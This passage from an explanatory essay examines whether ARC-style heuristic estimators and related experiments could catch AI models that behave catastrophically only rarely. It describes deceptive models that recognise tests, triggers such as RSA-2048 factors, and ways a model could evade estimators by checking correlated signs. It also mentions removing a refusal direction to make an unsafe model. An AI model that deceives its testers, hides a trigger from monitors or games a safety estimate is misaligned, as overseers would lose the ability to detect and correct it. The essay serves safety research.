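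6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

A square can't have a negative average. We could replace −1.2 with 0, which would be consistent with the proof, but then the estimates for the parts of a sum might no longer add up to the estimate for the whole, and we would throw away everything that went into the calculation. X and Z must be related through Y, so a better fix is to fill the gap with 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average 0.42. This works for pairs, but similar contradictions arise when an estimator tracks larger groups of units, and Christiano and colleagues know of no repair for those that avoids an exponential slowdown.

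A follow-up paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Someone who knows that a variable appears in 20 clauses and is never negated could predict that an estimate of 0.0048 is too low, so they should already have raised it.

Even an ideal estimator would sometimes get worse as it learned more. Suppose we want the sum of three numbers, each of which is 1 or −1, and know nothing else about them. The best guess is 0. If the numbers are 1, −1 and −1, the sum is −1, and learning only the first number moves the guess to 1, which is further off. Over many cases these errors average out, but an adversary could prevent this by choosing what to reveal. If a thousand such numbers add up to 0, revealing only the positive ones could move the estimate to 500.

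Letting an opponent add arguments does not always correct a misleading estimate. Christiano and colleagues describe a sum in which a third of the numbers are 2 and the rest are −1, each multiplied by a weight that shrinks along the sum. Two debaters take turns revealing numbers, one to push the estimate up and the other to push it down. The first moves it further with each turn, so the estimate can grow without limit although the true sum is finite. In their view, an estimate is a reasonable belief only if nobody has cherry-picked the arguments behind it. So far the problem seems confined to badly behaved quantities, and they say that finding it everywhere would call their whole project into question. Developers therefore have reason to care who supplied the arguments, especially if the source is an AI system they don't trust.

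They also concede that sampling is often more convincing. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is much better evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than an argument from its structure, which could leave out a key consideration. They defend structural arguments as a way to explain why a circuit behaves as it does and to estimate the probability of events too rare to sample.

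But overlooking a connection can also cause the largest errors when events are rare. In one of their own examples, 15 balls move without friction on a pool table, all starting in the left half at the same speed but in random directions. If we treat the balls as independent at every moment, we estimate that the chance of most of them being on the left approaches 50% exponentially fast. However, all 15 might start out moving almost exactly parallel to the centre line and far enough apart never to collide, in which case they would stay on the left for a long time. The chance of this shrinks only as 1/t¹⁵, where t is the time, which is eventually slower than any exponential decay. After long enough, this case accounts for nearly all of the remaining bias towards the left, but the estimate leaves it out completely.

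## How much error a safety decision can bear, and how much today's methods make

An estimate of a model's probability of causing a catastrophe can be wrong by a factor of a billion and still lead to the right decision, as long as the probabilities for safe and dangerous models differ by much more than that. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects such a difference because harmless models would almost never cause a catastrophe by accident, while deceptive ones would sometimes choose to cause one when a test fooled them.

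### A threshold in a wide gap

ARC doesn't give numbers for the two rates, so the numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose a doomsday device takes 30 design choices, and a harmless model would make each one by accident a tenth of the time, independently of the others. The harmless model's target probability p is then 10⁻³⁰. A deceptive model makes all 30 choices together once it decides to cause a catastrophe, so its p is roughly the chance that a test fools it into deciding to, say 10⁻¹².

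The developers reject any model whose estimated p is above 10⁻²¹. Their decision is wrong only if the harmless model's estimate is more than 10⁹ times too high, or the deceptive model's is too low by a factor of 10⁹ or more. With errors just under that size, the deceptive model's estimated p could fall almost anywhere between 10⁻³ and 10⁻²¹, and the decision would still be right. Ordinary testing couldn't tell the two models apart, because a billion test runs would almost certainly be clean for both.

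In general, if the two rates differ by a factor G, a threshold at their geometric mean tolerates errors of up to a factor of √G in either direction. Developers can also move the threshold to tolerate more error in one direction and less in the other. If they knew that the estimator never overestimates by more than a factor of 1,000, they could lower the threshold to 10⁻²⁷ and still catch the deceptive model even if its estimated rate were almost 10¹⁵ times too low.

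Setting the threshold, though, requires knowing roughly where the gap is. If a catastrophe took 18 accidental choices instead of 30, the harmless rate would be 10⁻¹⁸, and a threshold of 10⁻²¹ would reject harmless models even with perfect estimates. The assumption that the choices are independent matters just as much, because a legitimate project on dangerous viruses might lead a harmless model to make many of the 30 choices at once.

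### How the gap can close

The deceptive model's rate depends on how well it recognises tests. ARC's assumption that it will sometimes make a mistake is plausible, but those mistakes could be arbitrarily rare. If it failed to recognise a test with a probability of only 10⁻²⁸, its rate would be just 100 times the harmless model's. The best threshold would then be 10⁻²⁹, and an error of a factor of ten in the wrong direction would be enough to make the decision wrong.

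The order of the two rates can also reverse. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, recalls Paul Christiano's example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of the 617-digit number RSA-2048. Suppose each input in D included one random number of the right length. The chance that this number was one of the two factors would be about 10⁻³⁰⁸, so even a perfect estimate would make the AI look far safer than the harmless model. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods for it, but he thinks nobody has proposed a solution.

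The catastrophe detector C can also close the gap if it misses too many catastrophes. If C recognises only one in a million of the deceptive model's catastrophes, the rate at which it flags that model falls from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁸. This is still above the threshold of 10⁻²¹, but the margin for underestimates shrinks from a factor of 10⁹ to 1,000.

False alarms do more damage. If C wrongly flags one output in a billion from either model, the flagged rates are

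harmless: 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³⁰, or 1.000 × 10⁻⁹

deceptive: 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻¹², or 1.001 × 10⁻⁹

Both rates are far above 10⁻²¹, so the developers reject both models. Setting the threshold between the two rates would help only if the estimator's error were below about 0.05% and the models' false-alarm rates matched to similar precision. Wu and Hilton suggest defining catastrophe so strictly that a model could not trigger the detector by accident. Here, that would require a false-alarm rate well below one in a trillion, which nobody could confirm by running C on ordinary outputs.

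Finally, the estimator's own error may exceed a factor of a billion, which can easily happen when a method multiplies probabilities. For example, the deceptive model might act only if it sees three signs of a real opportunity, which always appear together, on 10⁻¹² of inputs. An estimator that treated the signs as independent would put p at 10⁻³⁶, too low by a factor of 10²⁴ and below the harmless model's rate. A careful deceptive model might well look for several signs with a common cause, so this error could be most likely for the models that developers want to catch.

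### What four uses of an estimate demand

Flagging a model, as in the example, requires an estimate that falls on the correct side of a fixed threshold. Ranking models is less demanding in one way, because an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change their order. An estimator that was always 10¹⁵ times too low would still rank them perfectly. But an estimator's errors may differ between models. The three-sign estimator would rank the deceptive model as safer than the harmless one, even though their true rates differ by a factor of 10¹⁸. Even with a correct ranking, developers wouldn't know whether the safest model is safe enough to deploy.

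Third, the estimate can serve as a training signal. Wu and Hilton note that if it changes smoothly with the model's weights, gradient descent can adjust the weights to lower it. Matolcsi describes this as treating the estimate as "a number you can make go down", without asking whether it equals the real catastrophe rate. As in ARC's training scheme, an attacker chooses input distributions that raise the estimate. The estimate can be off by any constant factor, as long as the changes that lower it also lower p.

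Training may lower the estimate without lowering p. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. Suppose a model acts on one sign that appears on 10⁻¹² of inputs, and the estimator gets this right. Training could make the model check three signs that always appear together, which would lower the estimate to 10⁻³⁶ if the estimator treated them as independent. The model would be as dangerous as before. An estimator that was accurate on networks not trained against it could therefore become badly wrong once it was used in training.

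Matolcsi thinks simpler versions of this idea are promising, but he doubts the attacker's job is feasible. The attacker has to describe a complicated distribution in which every input is realistic, and suspect that the model misbehaves somewhere in it, without being able to identify a bad input.

The most demanding use is in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The estimate has to support an upper limit on p, the real catastrophe rate. An assistant that handles a billion requests a day for three years gets about 10¹² requests. If its developers accept at most a one in a million chance of a catastrophe over that period, p can't be higher than about 10⁻¹⁸. Even a crude estimator could be enough. If it returned 10⁻³⁰ and someone had established that it was never more than 10⁹ times too low, p would be at most 10⁻²¹. But it is hard to establish such a limit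 on the error when nobody can measure p.

A safety case must also be based on the inputs the model will actually receive. For flagging, developers might choose a very broad D, hoping to include some convincing opportunities for harm. Suppose some realistic inputs are up to 10¹⁵ times rarer in D than in deployment. The real catastrophe rate could then be up to 10¹⁵ times higher than p, so a p of 10⁻³⁰ would guarantee only a rate of at most 10⁻¹⁵, which is too weak for this safety case.

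Knowing how a model works may not be enough to estimate how often it will behave catastrophically. Matolcsi imagines finding that a model does so when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once, and that each property appeared twice in 10,000 prompts. Treating the properties as independent gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always appeared together, the probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, 25 million times higher. The actual probability depends on how often the properties occur together in the prompts people write, and the model's weights may contain no information about that.

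The worst-case hardness results apply to all of these uses, because they hold for any fixed factor of error. A wider gap doesn't help, because the results cover even the widest one, where one network's p is exactly zero. Tolerating error therefore makes estimation easier only if the networks that matter are easier than the worst case.

### Estimating rare outputs over many inputs

Wu and Hilton tested how accurate estimates are when the true probability is known. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. A language model takes a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The rare event was a particular target token getting the highest score.

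The eight input distributions included random English words, Spanish tokens, hexadecimal characters and fragments of code. In each, every token was drawn independently of the others. The methods were developed on four of the distributions and gave similar results when tested on the other four.

To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,536 runs. In that many runs, the most likely targets would appear an average of 0.66 times and the least likely 0.00007 times, so ordinary sampling would usually estimate their probabilities as zero. Even the "true" values are rough at the bottom of the range, where a target appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

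Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the event happens when two particular words appear, each with an independent probability of 1/1,000, so that p = 10⁻⁶. Now sample from a new distribution in which each word appears half the time:

1. A quarter of the samples contain both words.
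2. For each word, the original distribution is 500 times less likely to include it, so each hit counts as (1/500)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶.
3. The average over all samples is ¼ × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, which is correct.

About 300 samples are enough for a standard error of 10%, while ordinary sampling needs about 100 million. But the smaller number is enough only if we know which words matter. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses gradients to estimate how much each token raises the target's score, then samples helpful tokens more often, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and spending more time where the target's score is high, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

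The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They fit a distribution to the model's internal values or scores on random inputs, and use it to estimate events that those inputs never produced. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the difference between the target's score and the highest score. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), applies the presumption of independence:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the activations from which it calculates its scores.
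2. Split each set of activations into two parts, one along a direction that is especially important for the target token and one containing everything else.
3. Treat the two parts as independent, so that any first part can go with any second part. This gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial combinations.
4. Return the fraction of these combinations that would make the target's score the highest.

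If the two parts contribute equally to the event, QLD needs about 1/√p runs to get a positive estimate, or about 32,000 for p = 10⁻⁹. If the event depends on one part alone, QLD has no advantage over sampling. The split makes the parts uncorrelated, but they may still be dependent, in which case the estimate is biased.

The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight distributions (lower is better). The last column uses Wu and Hilton's results for a different measure, the squared error of the logarithm. Assuming natural logarithms, the square root of that error can be converted into a typical factor by which the estimate is wrong.

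| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all targets | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | Factor of 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | Factor of 12 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | Factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | Factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | Factor of 5 |

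The single guess stands in for ordinary sampling, which would give an estimate of zero for nearly every target. A guess that ignores the model is typically wrong by only a factor of 14, because all the targets lie within a factor of 10,000 of each other. The best method is less than three times as accurate as that guess on this test, and both errors are far smaller than the factor of 10⁹ that the wide gap allowed.

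These figures also include Wu and Hilton's fitted correction, which turns estimates of zero into small positive numbers. Developers could not fit this correction in a real deployment. Without it, a deceptive model with an estimate of zero would fall below any threshold and pass.

The methods' losses vary a lot around their averages. On the four-layer model, the random walk had a loss of 0.55 for prompts that asked the model to continue a pattern, while the other importance-sampling method had a loss of 2.30. For Spanish tokens, the random walk did worse, at 2.19 against 1.66. QLD was barely better than the single guess for hexadecimal characters.

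Matolcsi calls the paper a negative result for ARC's methods because QLD, which was inspired by ARC's ideas, performed worse than importance sampling. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but levelled off at a higher loss than the importance-sampling methods. They attribute this to a poor independence assumption. But QLD is a very simple method. It uses only the end of the network and learns from ordinary inputs, so it can't detect a mechanism in an earlier layer that those inputs never activate. Its result is therefore only weak evidence against an estimator that analyses all the weights, though the experiment provides no evidence for one either.

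Importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, a weakness that this test doesn't expose. Gradients can guide it towards a token that a small model already scores fairly highly, but they would not help it find a factor of RSA-2048. Wu and Hilton also acknowledge that training with importance sampling amounts to ordinary adversarial training. They remain interested in activation extrapolation because it could reduce the probability of failures that nobody can find.

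### Estimating rare answers to a single prompt

Language models in everyday use choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can occasionally produce a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

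More sampling also changed which models looked safer. With only a few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 answers per request it gave them to more.

Another language model classified the answers, so false alarms matter here as they do for C. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer after 10,000 attempts each, even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that the judges miss.

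To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the inputs:

1. Compare the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and find a direction associated with refusing.
2. Partly remove that direction while the model runs, which creates an unsafe version that refuses less often.
3. Bring the unsafe version closer to the original, either by blending the two models' word probabilities or by letting the original take over after the first few words.
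4. Sample answers from this mixture, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the mixture.

With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The method worked at least as well as ordinary sampling for estimating how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts.

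The comparison is less informative for the rarest answers. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 ordinary samples produce one harmful answer on average, so the reference value is very uncertain. The comparison also leaves out requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer. Some published estimates are much lower, down to 5 × 10⁻¹², and 10,000 ordinary samples can't check them. These estimates may be too low, because a few hundred samples could miss a kind of harmful answer that the original model gives more often than the unsafe version does. Importance sampling is correct on average, but in such a case most runs underestimate the probability and a few overestimate it enormously.

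The wording of a request had a very large effect on the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3 to rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with one of the rewrites, about 300 million times higher. For the same request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate rose by a factor of about 10,000. Even if Phi-4's estimate for the original wording is far too low, a small change to the inputs can matter more than the errors of a reasonable estimator.

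The method requires a model's weights, so it is mainly useful to developers and people who study openly released models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studies models whose weights are unavailable to outsiders.

### Extrapolating from a small test to deployment

A different approach uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict the riskiest prompts in a much larger deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) first estimates each prompt's probability of producing a given harmful output. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to extrapolate from the highest probabilities.

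If r is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, Jones and colleagues' method assumes that −ln r shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 exceeds a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹, and one in 1,000 exceeds 8 × 10⁻⁷. The values of −ln r are about 20 and 14, so the factor is 0.7. The next two values are 9.8 and 6.9, so the method would predict that one prompt in 10,000 exceeds about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, and one in 100,000 exceeds about 10⁻³. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

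They checked the forecasts by generating 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two models' base versions on 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts, then forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence. Calculating this takes little compute, because it needs only a single run and no sampling, but it misses other wordings of the same information.

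The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten, was wrong by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates give developers false confidence.

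In another test, they forecast the chance of getting the harmful sentence at least once when each prompt gets one random answer. This chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce the sentence. They extrapolated from 1,000 prompts to as many as 500,000, reusing some of the 100,000 they had generated. The average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

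A smaller experiment used real sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer containing a key term. The forecasts were much closer, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the behaviour was much less rare. Jones and colleagues got similarly small errors when they forecast the highest probability of a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. They note that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

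The same study also tested whether forecasts could help choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attacks. The forecasts picked the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the two options' success probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time, so a comparison can go wrong fairly often even when the real gap is large.

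All these tests assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, and that the pattern among the riskiest prompts continues in larger samples. A deceptive model could break both assumptions. For the model that behaves well until 2032, the riskiest prompts in a test run before then would show only how its ordinary failures vary. Extrapolating from them to a billion prompts would not predict failures caused by a separate mechanism that none of them had activated.

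### How far the measurements are from the argument

The experiments measured different things, but they all checked their estimates using repeated runs or large sets of prompts, which limited how rare an event they could study.

| Source | What is rare | Smallest probability checked | What it was checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | An input that leads to a particular token | About 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 billion runs |
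| Angell and colleagues | A harmful answer to a particular request | About 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 answers per request |
| Jones and colleagues | A prompt with an unusually high chance of a harmful output | About 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 prompts per substance |

In the illustration, the deceptive model's rate of 10⁻¹² is a thousand times lower than the smallest of these, and the harmless model's rate of 10⁻³⁰ is 10²¹ times lower. Measuring a rate of 10⁻¹² with a standard error of 10% would take 23,000 times as many runs as Wu and Hilton used. That might be feasible for a very small model, but no feasible amount of sampling could confirm a rate of 10⁻³⁰.

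The behaviours studied are also much simpler than a catastrophe would be. Wu and Hilton studied single tokens, which a developer could easily filter out, and they note that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world. Matolcsi suggests the harder test of estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". He thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible because a story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways. If ChatGPT can search the internet as it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

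Researchers could still test estimators at 10⁻³⁰ by building networks whose p they already know. If the input bits are independent fair coin flips, a network that outputs 1 only when 100 particular bits are all 1 has a p of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and one that checks only 40 bits has a p of about 9 × 10⁻¹³. An estimator that couldn't tell these two apart would fail even when the gap is wide. Success would be less informative, because the mechanism in such a network is far easier to read than anything training is likely to produce.

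## Asking the estimate to know only what the model or its training knows

If a network's builder says which 100 bits it checks, estimating how often it will respond to them is easy. ARC's main argument is that trained networks are similar, because the process that produced a network had whatever information makes that network unusual. An estimator with the same information should therefore be able to tell whether the network is dangerous, even if it can't estimate p accurately.

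### The argument from the training process

The Alignment Research Center imagines an assistant that does something catastrophic whenever its input satisfies a particular 3-CNF formula, F. Let p be the probability that an input satisfies F. If somebody picked F at random, multiplying the probabilities of satisfying each clause gives the exact average of p over all the formulas they might have picked, which is a reasonable estimate. If training selected F because it has many satisfying assignments, the same estimate could be far too low, because it leaves out a fact about how F was selected. The training process is an "existence proof" that this fact can be obtained with no more computation than training takes.

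ARC therefore hopes to train an estimator in parallel with the model. The estimator would begin by treating the network as random. Each time training adjusted the weights, the estimator would update its estimate to reflect the information that led to the adjustment.

The claims in this argument have very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| No efficient method can estimate p within a fixed factor for every F | Proved, given standard assumptions |
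| If somebody picked F at random, the average over random formulas is a fair estimate | The average is exact; calling it fair is a judgement |
| If training selected F, that average can be badly wrong | Examples show this |
| A process as cheap as training can have the missing information | Argued: training is such a process |
| An estimator can collect the information while training runs | Hoped for |
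| The information is enough to expose any model that would cause a catastrophe deliberately | Hoped for |

Without the missing information, an estimate can be far too low. For random formulas with 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses, the average p is about 10⁻⁵⁸⁰. If whoever built F planted a secret assignment in it, p is at least 10⁻³⁰¹, so the average is too low by a factor of at least 10²⁷⁸. The secret assignment is only 1,000 bits long, and the builder never had to search for it. An estimator could correct the error without those bits, because knowing that a secret assignment exists is enough to show that p is at least 10⁻³⁰¹.

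That is still far below any threshold developers are likely to set. They would also need an input distribution D in which the secret assignment was much less rare.

### Nobody has to solve F

The hardness results apply to a method that receives only a network and must be right about every network. ARC's estimator also receives information from training, and it only has to be right on average over a reference class. If F has a satisfying assignment that nobody planted and nobody can find, the estimator may miss it. ARC can tolerate this as long as a model can't plan around an assignment it doesn't have, because any catastrophe would then be an accident.

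A reader of ARC's 2024 post asked how its methods differ from certified robustness, which means proving that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer. ARC replied that it wants best guesses, because bounds that hold with certainty become very loose after a few layers. It conceded that it's hard to know whether best guesses are reasonable, especially after training a model to lower them.

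The estimator also has to gather information during training, because indistinguishability obfuscation could in principle hide everything about a finished network except its input-output behaviour. In his 2026 overview of the Alignment Research Center's research, Michael Winer says the way around this is to watch training and record each new structure as it appears in the weights. Whenever the model learned a fact, the estimator's advice would gain the same fact. Suppose the model learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer, and no human knows this. An estimator without that fact could rate a proposal to use the chemicals as harmless.

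Winer cites arguments from cryptography that extracting all such facts from a finished model would be completely infeasible. He thinks they can likely be extracted during training, but this has not been shown. Even if they can, a company may keep building on a base model that it trained years earlier, when nobody was recording anything. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, understood ARC's position to be that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

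It isn't obvious what form the recorded information should take. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games without any training data. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, determines all its weights. In one sense that program is a complete description of what training put into the network, but using it would mean repeating the training. Winer suggests that the recorded information might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

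Winer describes the aim as turning a worst-case problem into an average-case one. A trained network is very unusual among random networks, but it may be typical of some other class, and the advice would describe that class. Winer admits that many of these ideas are half-baked, and that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example. He says it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find an example it could fully understand.

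### Whether the search is affordable

Even if the information exists, an estimator has to find it with a reasonable amount of computation. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an argument that it can. If explaining a model's behaviour never takes more parameters than the model has, then an exhaustive search for the explanation takes no longer than an exhaustive search for the model. If training instead improves the model through small random changes, the argument has to show that each change to the model requires a change to the explanation that is no larger. ARC thought that an argument covering this kind of search could very plausibly cover gradient descent too.

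But explanations can be larger than the things they explain. ARC's counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation for a correlation between cells might be a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answers that such a pattern can create a large correlation only if it often arises by chance in a random grid. A search that uses as much computation as running the grid would therefore also find it.

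This answer is weaker for rare catastrophes. A pattern that arises in one run in a trillion could account for nearly all of p without turning up in a search with a feasible amount of compute. ARC would need something else, such as the record of training, to guide the search towards it.

ARC conjectured that finding explanations is no harder than finding and running the model. It claimed only that the conjecture looked plausible and that it had found no clear counterexample. If the conjecture is false, developers might be unable to train a classifier to distinguish actions that keep people safe from actions that tamper with the sensors, even with perfect labels for every example. ARC had no strong argument that either finding explanations or training such a classifier is always feasible.

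The reader who asked about certified robustness also objected that tracking how parts of a network are related would take too much computation. ARC wants to model all the layers together, and the number of possible relationships grows with the square of the network's size. A trillion parameters form about 5 × 10²³ pairs. ARC replied that it would track only the correlations that gradient descent had selected and treat the others as random, since the model's behaviour should not depend much on the exact values of correlations that training did not control. The reader still thought the plan was unlikely to work, because so many correlations might matter. ARC's representative agreed that everything turning out as hoped was "not that likely".

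### What "knows" could mean

Researchers at ARC often told Matolcsi that an estimate only has to reflect what the model knows, or what gradient descent knows. He tried for a year to understand this and still can't explain it. It could mean that the estimate has to reflect any probabilities that training built into the weights because they improved the model's performance. In Matolcsi's test case, the estimator has to predict how often ChatGPT's reply to ten random words ends in a death threat. The model didn't need to work out that frequency to perform well in training, and Matolcsi can't say what the idea would require of the estimator there.

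The phrase could also refer to a probability that the model uses when it plans. A deceptive model waiting for an opportunity presumably has some idea of how likely the opportunity is. Matolcsi would like to extract that belief but points out that this is more or less the problem ARC started with, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In ELK, the developers want to know what a model believes, for example whether a diamond is still in its vault, when the model may prefer to mislead them. Matolcsi doesn't see how pushing a distribution through the network would help, because the belief is present in the single run in which the model makes its plan.

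Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, has since given an answer that doesn't require reading the model's beliefs. If a chess program deliberately played badly in certain games, its estimated chance of winning one of them would be low, because the calculation would have to include whatever was making it lose. This would be true even though the estimator would never report that the program wasn't trying. Similarly, developers could ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong. Christiano expects that probability to jump when a model starts trying to take over.

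This is a good answer to the objection that the method reduces to ELK, though it assumes that a working estimator exists. Christiano admits that the method fails if a model can take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. He suggests asking what investigators would find if they shut down every AI system at the most damning moment, but says that even this would be far from bulletproof.

### Where explanation should stop

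Matolcsi's biggest worry about ARC's plan is that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data, and an estimator has to treat this as a brute fact. But then it could also treat "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, and a deceptive model might fit that description throughout testing.

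Explaining too much is also a problem. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two facts. An estimator that searched for an explanation of both might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it could explain the deception.

A supporter of ARC's plan replied that gradient descent already makes such choices. Reducing the loss somehow determines which facts the model memorises and which it derives from something more general, without anyone specifying this. A search for explanations could do the same if its loss function were similar enough to the model's. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, because the choices gradient descent makes are good for performance but don't necessarily get rid of scheming. The search for explanations has to uncover scheming reliably, even when this doesn't help explain the model's performance,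 while ignoring countless other details that are equally irrelevant to performance.

In 2026, Christiano said ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. It had previously been willing to accept some facts about computations without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Under the new aim, if losing its queen made a model 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, the estimator would have to derive this from how the model and the game work, and do so more accurately than by playing out games and counting the results. Unexplained facts would be allowed only for data from an unknown source, such as human writing.

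Christiano also thinks ARC no longer needs to decide which details deserve an explanation. The advice would cover all the structure that training put into the network, and could be roughly as long as the network's list of parameters. The estimator would treat the remaining details as random and handle them more accurately the longer it ran. ARC would prefer any brute facts about the data to be simple. Recording that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no reasonable learning method would adopt it as a starting point.

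This is clearer than requiring the estimator to match what a model knows, and Christiano says it is easier to prove wrong. It is also much harder to achieve. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

### Facts about the world that are not in the weights

A model's weights may contain no information about how often certain properties occur together in real prompts, as in Matolcsi's example of prompts that are untrue, unnecessary and unkind. According to him, ARC's position is that an estimator should use any such correlation the model has learned, but doesn't need the others. He finds this reasonable for deception, since a model can't exploit a correlation it has no information about. But he thinks it makes the estimates nearly useless for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because a model will usually have no information about how often some odd prompt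 will make it misbehave.

Winer proposes using sampling for the world but not for the model. Gradient descent has heavily optimised a model's weights to look good to its developers, and quite possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised the natural world this way unless someone has tampered with the data, so it's safer to assume that unseen inputs resemble those already seen.

He gives the example of inputs that follow a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown average. Developers can estimate the average from a sample, then calculate the model's behaviour over the whole curve. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true average is 0, and a model misbehaves when its input is above 5. Then p, the probability that it misbehaves, is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. With 100 observed inputs, the error in the average is typically about 0.1, so the estimate of p is off by a factor of about 1.7. Estimating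 p as accurately by running the model on random inputs would take about 13 million runs.

But the calculation relies on the bell curve. Suppose one input in 1,000 comes from a second group centred on 7. The true p is then about 3,400 times higher, and a sample of 100 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none from that group. Winer acknowledges that the method needs a prior assumption about what the distribution could look like. For rare events, that assumption may matter more than anything in the data. He also says ARC has spent very little time on this part of the plan.

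When a model uses tools, Christiano says, the estimator would also have to learn facts about the world, such as "when I type a mathematical expression into the calculator, I get an accurate result". To choose which facts to learn, ARC would look for everything about the environment that helps predict the model's loss. Christiano expects this to include at least everything the model could have learned, since the model learns by reducing the same loss. This defines "what training knows" more precisely than Matolcsi was able to, although ARC hasn't tested it.

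It's also risky to explain events by someone's goals. We can predict that a shop will have food tomorrow because its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. Matolcsi worries that an estimator could predict in the same way that a vault's cameras will show a diamond, because a competent AI wants them to. That explanation would be just as true if the AI had stolen the diamond and hacked the cameras. The problem gets worse if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the job. Christiano accepts that ARC's methods would leave developers uncertain about the new AI, and says the plan was never meant to guarantee that every future system is safe.

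### A trigger that no test can contain

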